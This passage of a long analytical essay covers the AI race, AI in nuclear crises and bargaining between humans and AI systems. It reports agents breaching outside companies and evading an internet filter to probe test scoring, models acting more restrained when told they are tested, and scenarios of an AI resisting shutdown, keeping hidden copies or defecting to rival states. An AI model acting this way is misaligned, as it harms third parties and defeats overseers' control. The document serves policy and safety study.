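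A lead also helps only if someone can decide to use it to slow down. Several competing companies hold America's lead over China. If OpenAI is a year ahead of every Chinese developer but only a month ahead of Anthropic, it can't pause for six months without falling behind Anthropic. The government could order all American companies to slow down together, but the Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate.

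Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use a lead as Aschenbrenner hoped. He expected Washington to set up an international safety regime from a position of strength, but he did not make clear how it would get China to accept the regime, or how it would reach superintelligence without provoking an attack. The plan also needs a government that cares about alignment, and they see little sign of this in the current administration.

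### Whether going faster would be safer

The Perry World House and RAND collection contains opposite answers to this question. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because no state can tell how close its rivals are or how they would react. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, it might also calm relations by simulating the effects of a blockade or sanctions, so that leaders misread each other less often.

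Her argument works only if rivals can follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power. She accepts that this creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is open while its rival is secretive may be at a disadvantage.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks that speed is itself the danger. Writing in 2025, he notes that two years earlier companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, whereas outside testers now often had only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. Brundage argues that more efficient testing does not fully explain the shorter test periods, because companies would then be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model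 that flattered users excessively, and users reported that widely available coding systems cheated on problems.

Kreps and Brundage also assume very different timelines. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long dangerous period to shorten. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, that dangerous period can be shortened only a little, and a lot of safety work remains. Progress since they wrote fits his timeline better than hers, although neither predicted date has arrived.

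The arrival of AGI might not end the uncertainty either, since each state would then wonder how soon its rival would have superintelligence. Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed, and competition may make openness harder to achieve. Knowing a rival's true capability could prevent a war caused by misjudgement. But as Armstrong and colleagues showed, it can also tempt a leader with a rival close behind to take more risks with safety, which Kreps doesn't discuss.

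### Whether the United States and China are racing

For years, American officials have described AI as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance".

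Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from it. Abraham and colleagues also mention evidence that China may care more about putting AI to wide use than about building the most advanced models.

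American policy is less consistent than the rhetoric. Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research.

China's public silence is fairly weak evidence that its government is not racing, however, because a government that was racing might well hide it, as the United States did with the original Manhattan Project. Chinese companies clearly compete with American ones to build better models. There therefore seems to be a commercial race in AI and an American political campaign to win it, but no clear evidence of a Chinese government race to superintelligence.

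The story of a race could still become self-fulfilling. In a trust dilemma, a state that expects its rival to race should race too, even if it would have preferred restraint. If enough American officials say that a race is under way, Chinese officials may reasonably decide to join it.

### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles Aschenbrenner's reasoning applied to a company, which will slow down for safety only if it has a lead.

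Accidents then led two companies to pause some of their training, which pledges had not done. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies paused without waiting for all their competitors to agree to do the same. This suggests that they had come to see carrying on as riskier for themselves, though the pauses didn't set them back much. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after the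 delay ended.

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry didn't need to slow down, although he said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI probably made the easiest of the three commitments, since an evaluator can watch a company work without slowing it down much.

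OpenAI went further later that month, saying it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around a filter meant to limit its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Giving up a planned product is a more expensive form of restraint. But on 30 September its competitor Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first.

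The day before, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. These measures concern how companies supervise their work but do not limit its speed. Three days earlier, just after Washington announced talks on AI with Beijing, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

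The evaluators could do more to encourage restraint than the accord if companies let them report what they find. Leaderboards already show each company how capable its competitors are, but a company considering slowing down also needs to know whether the others are being careful. All six signatories of the accord are American, so they would still have to guess how careful developers in China are being.

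## Crises in which machines advise, decide or act unbidden

Competition pushes armies as well as companies to hand work to machines they do not yet fully understand. In a crisis, a machine can simply advise, as the Soviet warning system did in 1983 when it reported missiles that did not exist and Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether the warning was real. It can also make a decision that people have delegated to it, or act without an order from anyone, as AI agents did several times in 2026. Even a machine that is still a tool, in the sense that people set its goals and can stop it, could start a war by mistake.

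Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A promise about who gives the order does not cover the advice behind it, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who decide.

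### From a warning to a launch

AI can make a nuclear crisis more dangerous without being part of any nuclear system. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, explains how in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. If AI speeds up conventional warfare, a government may fear losing the war, or its leaders, before it has time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It may then plan to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed, or authorize field commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Both save time by giving up the chance to discover that a warning was false. People in a hurry also rely more on intuition than on careful checking.

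People may trust a machine too much, which is called automation bias. Horowitz cites experiments by psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft because they trusted their system's identification of the targets.

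Alarms from even a very accurate warning system can be hard to interpret. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand (the numbers here are invented). If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 0.1% of alarms are genuine. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand, about half of them are. So the officer on duty has to combine the alarm with a political judgement that the system can't supply.

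In practice nobody would know these error rates, because there are no large datasets on nuclear attacks and developers would have to train the system on simulated ones. Horowitz expects that, as users gain experience with a new technology, they will trust it too much at first, then too little, and finally about the right amount. This is plausible for most military software, but warning officers experience only false alarms, never real attacks. And if AI improves every few months, much of their experience will be with a system that the army has already replaced.

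An enemy could also mislead the machine by hacking it, feeding it false signals or corrupting its training data. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. People can be fooled too, but a trick that works on one copy of a program will usually work on every copy, whereas a second officer might question a report that the first accepted.

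The last mechanism needs two automated forces. Suppose that software on each side watches the other's alert level, and puts the chance of an imminent attack at 10% plus a fraction $k$ of the other side's estimate. The two estimates then settle at

$$p = \frac{0.1}{1-k}.$$

They settle at 20% if $k$ is 0.5 but climb to 67% if $k$ is 0.85, although neither side planned anything. In the example that introduced crisis stability, a state with exposed forces had reason to strike above 60%, and one with secure submarines only above 95%. At 67%, therefore, only the exposed states would go to war.

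People also react to each other's alerts, but more slowly. In this example, it takes 14 rounds of reaction to pass 60%. Rounds of six hours would leave three and a half days for someone to make a phone call, while rounds of one second would leave only 14 seconds. Trading programs reacting to each other helped cause the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. Unlike missile strikes, trades can be reversed, and the exchanges cancelled some of the worst ones afterwards.

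### Who would automate, and the Dead Hand

Armies have good reasons to resist handing decisions to machines. They want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over how a war escalates. In 2016, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted to keep a man in the loop on the new B-21.

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to automate its nuclear forces depends mainly on its confidence in its second strike. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes may accept a faster but less reliable system, while a state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from one. On this view, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to automate than the United States. AI able to track submarines could therefore do harm both by weakening a state's deterrent and by giving that state a reason to automate what is left.

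The best-known test case is Perimeter, which Western writers call the "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for passing launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff fell silent. By most accounts, it would also have fired rockets that transmitted the order to attack. At first sight it contradicts the thesis, because the Soviet Union of the 1980s had thousands of warheads, many on submarines, and few states have ever been better equipped to retaliate.

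The thesis holds if confidence in a second strike includes confidence that somebody will be alive to order it. Soviet leaders worried about a sudden attack that would kill them first, and more missiles would not have solved that problem. The weak point was command, which AI-guided drones or cyberattacks might threaten again. This reading is probably right, but it makes predictions harder, because outsiders can count a state's missiles more easily than they can measure its leaders' fear.

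Two other motives could explain Perimeter, though neither fits it well. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may automate because they distrust their own soldiers, but a Soviet leadership mainly worried about disloyal officers is unlikely to have built a system that gave local commanders launch authority. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) mentions experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. That would give even a secure state a motive to automate, but only if it told its rivals about the system, and Moscow kept Perimeter secret.

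Perimeter might have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow his death can wait to see whether a warning is real. But it also created a new way for a nuclear war to begin by accident, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

### Crises played by language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which copies of a single language model governed eight invented countries. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to get into arms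 races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

Those models are long out of date. Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had three newer ones play against each other as leaders of two nuclear superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level.

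| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

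GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, but the result is a reason not to assume that a machine will show restraint when time is short. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but the game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident. This turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, a final nuclear warning and a broad nuclear campaign, into all-out war.

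The models look much more restrained in the larger study by Jensen and colleagues, who gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so different models can't fully explain the difference in results. Part of the difference comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. Over 16 turns, a 2% risk per turn gives a 28% chance that a given player uses a nuclear weapon at some point, which is still far below the figures in the table. The rest probably comes from the design of the games, which had a winner and a loser, and an opponent that kept escalating.

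Inconsistent answers may worry an official seeking advice more than the average answer does, because an official who asks once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others.

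Language can also affect a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country whose enemy could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English figure to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese to the same English prompt produced 37%. Five of the models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language. The set-up was extreme, since launching always won the game at no risk, but it is hard to defend using an adviser whose recommendations on nuclear war depend on the language it reasons in.

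### What the games cannot show

A model may behave differently in a game than in a defence ministry. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added a sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values, every model's score fell, and the average dropped to 7.3. The chance of winning was the most important factor for 17 models without the extra sentence, while civilian deaths were the most important for 12 with it. A model may therefore seem restrained partly because it has detected a test, or aggressive partly because it has detected a game, in which there is no reason not to launch.

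The games show even less about human commanders. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models' answers. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with people in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices resembled the people's at first and then diverged. The models' explanations stressed cooperation and stability and contained little adversarial reasoning, almost the opposite of the scheming that Payne recorded. The design of the game seems to determine much of what researchers find.

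A real commander can also ask for more information, consult an ally or delay the decision. The multiple-choice format left out these options. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, the models chose it 19% of the time.

Human commanders can die, and Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may lack anything comparable. He concedes that the human record is short. No great-power crisis has yet led to nuclear use, so nobody knows what people would do under the pressure that his games put on the models.

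None of these studies tests what officials do with a machine's advice. This is the biggest gap, because such models are most likely to be used for advice. A minister might ignore a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, or she might become a little more used to the idea each time she reads such advice.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attacker was probably a large group of its own agents in a hacking test (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find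 out how the test was scoring them.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. British government testers then tried an early version of GPT-6 Astra, without some of its safeguards, in a simulated network. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model.

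Nobody mistook these events for acts of war, but a similar intrusion into a Chinese air-defence network during a crisis over Taiwan could be mistaken for one. Chinese investigators might correctly trace it to an American data centre, then wrongly conclude that Washington ordered it. That conclusion would be reasonable, since some Chinese military researchers already treat American AI companies as an extension of the state. An intrusion with no obvious purpose could also look like preparation for an attack.

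Washington would deny it, but it would also deny a real attack. It might not know the truth in time, since even OpenAI took a week after the July break-in ended to recognize its own agents. Horowitz notes that it is particularly hard to signal that a software event was an accident. Convincing evidence might include the internal records of one of America's most advanced AI systems, which no government would want to show a rival during a crisis.

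In 86% of Payne's simulated games, an accident changed a side's action, and only that side knew it was an accident. Some models then exploited the accident, reasoning that the opponent now believed them willing to take greater risks. Real governments might be tempted to do the same. Worse, once everyone knows that AI agents sometimes attack on their own, a government can launch a deliberate attack and blame a rogue agent, which makes a truthful claim that an attack was accidental less believable.

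Most such intrusions will probably lead only to an angry statement, because governments suffer intrusions all the time without going to war. The danger is that an agent will disturb a military warning or command system when the system's owners already expect an attack. As with the false alarms, the same evidence is far more alarming in a crisis than on an ordinary day. Such a coincidence becomes more likely as companies run more agents.

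### Why machines might calm a crisis

Tired, angry or badly trained soldiers make fatal mistakes, and Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead governments to misjudge each other. Software that recognizes a missile launch sooner would also give a leader more time to think. Horowitz also considers too little trust in machines a danger, because an officer who distrusts a good system may ignore it when it correctly identifies a warning as false.

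Some of Payne's games support this hope. When GPT-5.2 played both sides of an alliance crisis, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. But when Claude played itself, it used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended by the seventh.

There is less evidence that machines judge opponents better than people do. Payne argued in earlier work, cited by Rendall and colleagues, that an AI programmed to treat its opponents as rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. In his 2026 games, the models usually forecast their opponents' moves well but were badly wrong at some of the most important moments. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack because it assumed that GPT-5.2 feared Gemini's larger nuclear arsenal. GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign instead.

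The case for using machines in a crisis is strongest when they can flag a warning as doubtful but can't order a launch. The worst such a system can do is delay a response. A state with a secure second strike can tolerate the delay, but one with vulnerable forces may lose them by waiting. The governments most likely to panic would therefore also have the most reason to refuse such a system.

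## Conflict and bargaining between humans and AI systems

In the crises described so far, the parties were governments, even when machines advised them or acted without orders. On the successor view, an AI system could itself become a party, with aims that no government gave it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) uses the bargaining theory of war to ask whether people and such a system would fight or reach an agreement.

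### Why a bargain might fail

Goldstein assumes an AI that has goals in conflict with people's, can predict how they will respond to it, and is roughly as powerful as they are. The assumption about power matters because a much weaker system would be no threat, and a much stronger one would have almost no need for strategy.

Goldstein imagines how AI systems without a government could become able to fight a war. They would start by going on strike at the companies that use them, then pool money for research, and eventually pay for their own police. They might not need a state, since most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems with few rights could rebel inside a country with weak institutions. All of this is speculative, but about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face without any such institutions, so some coordination seems easy for AI systems.

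Conflicting goals still don't make war likely, because fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared. But a deal can fail if they disagree about who would win. If people put their own chance at $h$, the AI puts its own at $a$, and war destroys a share $d$, a bargain acceptable to both exists only if

$$(h + a)(1 - d) \le 1.$$

If fighting would destroy 20% of what is at stake, two sides that each claim a 60% chance of winning can still agree on a split, because each expects to get 48% by fighting. If each claims a 70% chance, each demands at least 56%, and no split can satisfy both.

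Goldstein thinks that humans and AI systems are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a conflict between them. Nobody has fought a war of this kind, and an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of victory. Rendall and colleagues add that analysts can't count AI as they count planes or missiles. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same data. Some people may be so sure that machines will stay docile that they put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

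An intelligent AI might still fail to avoid a wasteful war. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats bargaining as a separate skill from intelligence. Intelligent parties can have different ideas of fairness, or each can commit itself to a demand that the other has committed to refusing.

Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a bargain, particularly if the AI is growing stronger. Goldstein points out that some of the things they would bargain over are sources of power. If the AI accepts an off-switch, or people give one up, the side that conceded is weaker in every later dispute. Granting the AI a limited right to improve itself would likewise shift a limited amount of power to it. Gradual shifts may leave room for repeated bargaining, so he worries most about sudden jumps in ability.

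A war could also be hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have often settled on obvious limits, such as a river, a border or the line between soldiers and civilians. These limits work because each side has something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be in human cities.

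Goldstein therefore suggests creating similarities, for instance by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. This would give the two sides a clear border to respect, but it would also give the AI systems a base, which seems a large concession in return. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed that enemies publish "price lists" for acts of war. Such a list might match each human city with a cluster of computers.

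### Shutdown as a first strike

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI might see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. They have concentrated instead on machines that carry out an assigned objective in harmful ways nobody foresaw.

An AI that only partly shares its company's goals would have reason to fear being replaced or retrained. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) notes that a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The law lets the company delete or retrain its software at will, and the police would help if the software resisted. An update the company considers routine would therefore end the AI's pursuit of its own goals.

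An AI that harmed a company's chief executive to avoid being shut down could expect reprisals from everyone else, so it has reason to attack only if it can permanently disable humanity. People who foresee this have the same reason to make the shutdown permanent. The company also has too little reason to be careful, because it gets most of the benefit of a shutdown while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

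Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first, and "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. If its opponent is peaceful, each side gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If its opponent is hostile, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Each side therefore attacks and gets 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. This result depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values, and that order depends on the assumption that the attacker has the advantage. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, including one in which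 each side does best by matching the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Nuclear powers usually ease the fear of a disarming first strike by maintaining a secure second strike, meaning forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. The equivalent for an AI would be hidden copies that could survive any shutdown, which people trying to prevent a loss of control want to rule out. People could instead try to deter an AI by threatening things it wants. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" that would destroy valuable resources if an AI took over, but like the Soviet Perimeter system, it could go off by mistake. Ordinary legal penalties would not deter an AI that already expected people to delete it.

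### From mutual attack to trade

The simplest concession would be a promise not to delete AI systems. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is inexpensive, but the promise offers little to a system with a goal, because a company can store a model forever without running it.

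Salib and Goldstein show why even a stronger right of this kind might fail. Suppose it guarantees an obedient AI 1,500 instead of 0, and leaves the people who exploit it with 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI obeys because fighting back would get it only 1,000, and people still exploit it because leaving it alone would get them only 3,000. But if exploiting an obedient AI without the right got people only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would be left with less than 3,000. The AI would also expect people to withdraw the right, since whatever it gains comes from them.

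Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that corporations and nation-states already have such rights. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack. But a court could enforce an agreement in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes.

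In the example, each side gains 3 from every honest trade, and trade can continue, whereas an attack can happen only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. This raises the value of peace in the bottom-right cell of the table above 5,000, so attacking is no longer the best reply to a peaceful opponent.

Attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so each side needs some trust that the other will trade. If a future of trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side does better by trading when it thinks the other is more than 17% likely to trade. The threshold rises to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to 99.9% if it is worth only 5,001. Large gains from trade therefore make the arrangement much safer than gains that barely exceed the value of an attack.

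Salib and Goldstein argue that a law granting these rights would itself help build trust, because it would show that people understood the gains and meant to cooperate. But the AI would first have to believe the law was real. Developers control nearly everything a system sees and often put it in invented situations to test it, so it may have trouble telling a genuine offer from an experiment. This is a problem for any deal with an AI, and developers make it worse when they routinely deceive their systems in tests.

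The evidence that trade promotes peace is encouraging, but all of it concerns humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found that about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war.

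### How long people would have something to sell

The calculation of 1,667 trades gives a trade in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This is too quick. If each trade is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, the total can never exceed

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which is above 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. The same limit applies if $\delta$ is the chance that trade survives each round. With one trade a day, trade can be worth more than an attack only if the chance of its ending within a year is below about 20%. With one a month, the chance must be below about 0.7%. Growing gains from trade would loosen these limits, but a side that expects the relationship to end soon may still prefer to attack.

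Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed last round. If both sides knew when people would stop being useful, the AI would have reason to attack on that date, people would have reason to attack just before it, and the AI before that.

Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to address how long people would stay useful to AI systems. This is the principle that a party can profitably hire someone worse at a job if its own time is worth more elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, an AI earns $1,000 from an hour of chip time and would need half an hour to direct a robot to repair a server. A person would take three hours and charge $50 an hour. Directing the robot would cost the AI $500 in lost earnings, so it pays the person $150 instead, even though it is better at the job.

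Trade can keep the peace between humans and an AI only if the AI is short of something people don't use. People don't need specialized chips to live, so an AI short of chips might employ them for a very long time. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Data centres need both chips and electricity, so human safety would depend on which ran short first, which makes trade a fragile basis for a permanent peace.

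*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a November 2026 paper, raises the broader objection that a far stronger party has little reason to keep a bargain. Salib and Goldstein agree that an all-powerful AI would gain nothing from cooperation, but they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before this was true. It would need weapons that could kill people using few resources and leave everything else intact, and it would have to win before people could destroy what it wanted. Even an AI that could win would have reason to fight only if winning were worth more to it than continued trade.

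In the bargaining model, peace could survive a large gap in power, but the terms might be poor for humans. If an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of everything, both sides would still do better with a deal in which people keep between about 1% and 2%. That share might be plenty if the economy had grown a thousandfold, but otherwise it might not cover the land and energy that people need to live.

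### Whether there is anyone to bargain with

The game has two players, but there are many people and there may be many AI systems. Salib and Goldstein think the first AGI might well count as one actor, because its copies would share goals and could coordinate. The July attack only partly supports this, because many of the agents never joined in.

A participant in the online discussion *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* finds it plausible that a powerful, unified AI that cared nothing for people would try to take control. If the AI were divided or cared somewhat about people, he thinks the outcome would be hard to predict. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, so that they find it harder to rebel together. But nobody could then make a promise on behalf of all of them. Ordinary contracts avoid part of this problem, because each system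 can keep or break its own, but even if a thousand systems kept theirs, people would not be protected from one that was capable of a decisive attack.

Bargaining is harder when an AI system's goals are unstable. In Chupilkin's tests, one added sentence made language models much less willing to start a war. If a system's priorities can change that easily, its promises may not outlast the conversation. Developers can also retrain a system after it has signed a contract, and what the original was promised may not serve the new version's goals. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore suits a future AI with stable goals better than today's models.

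### Whether rights would speed up displacement

An AI that can own property can become rich and could spend its money on weapons, political influence or research to make itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein call this a serious concern and would make an AI's rights conditional on its not using its wealth to become better able to harm people. Courts could also fine an AI that owned property. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs the right to copy or improve themselves freely, because the copies could soon outnumber people and a sudden gain in ability could upset the balance between humans and AIs. They also would not give AIs broad privacy rights, which could hide such a gain. They conclude that the rights they would grant, if they affect the threat of conflict at all, are much more likely to reduce it than to increase it.

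Salib and Goldstein make a stronger case that giving AIs property and contract rights would help prevent an attack than that people would remain in charge afterwards. People can lose control without violence. An AI that honoured every contract could gradually buy most of the world's land, power stations and companies from people who were glad to sell. This would be a lawful version of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, and property rights could speed it up. Voters could tax the AI's wealth, but taxes high enough to stop the process would also remove much of the AI's reason to keep trading.

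### When rival governments bid for an AI's help

The human player in this game represents many governments and companies, some of which fear each other more than they fear AI. Salib and Goldstein mention that an AI might try to escape to its owner's competitor in exchange for resources or a little freedom. Lukas Gloor similarly suggests that an AI might offer to help foreign governments dominate the world.

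An invented example shows how much this could weaken the human side. Suppose an AI would have a 20% chance of beating two equally strong states if they fought together, and war would again destroy 20% of everything. The AI's expected share from fighting is then 16% of the original total. If the states concede that share and split the rest equally, each keeps 42%.

Suppose that the AI and one of the states would have a 90% chance of beating the other state. Together they expect 72%. If the state takes 50% and the AI 22%, both do better than under the joint settlement, while the other state expects only 8%. To avoid this, the other state would offer the AI more. The two states could keep outbidding each other until the AI got as much as 64% and its ally only 8%. Both states would do far better if they both refused to ally with the AI, but only if each trusted the other to refuse.

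An AI's promise to its ally is no more credible than a promise from any other party that is growing stronger. In 1519 the Tlaxcalans, longtime enemies of the Aztecs, allied with a few hundred Spaniards under Hernán Cortés. Together they defeated the Aztecs in 1521. The Tlaxcalans kept some privileges but were Spanish subjects for the next three centuries.

A prudent government might therefore turn the AI down. In the example, a state that expects its rival to refuse should accept an offer of 50% only if it is at least 84% sure that the AI will keep its word. But if it expects its rival to accept, refusing would leave it with 8%, so it needs to be only 16% sure. A government that is losing a war, or thinks it is losing the AI race, might accept despite the risk.

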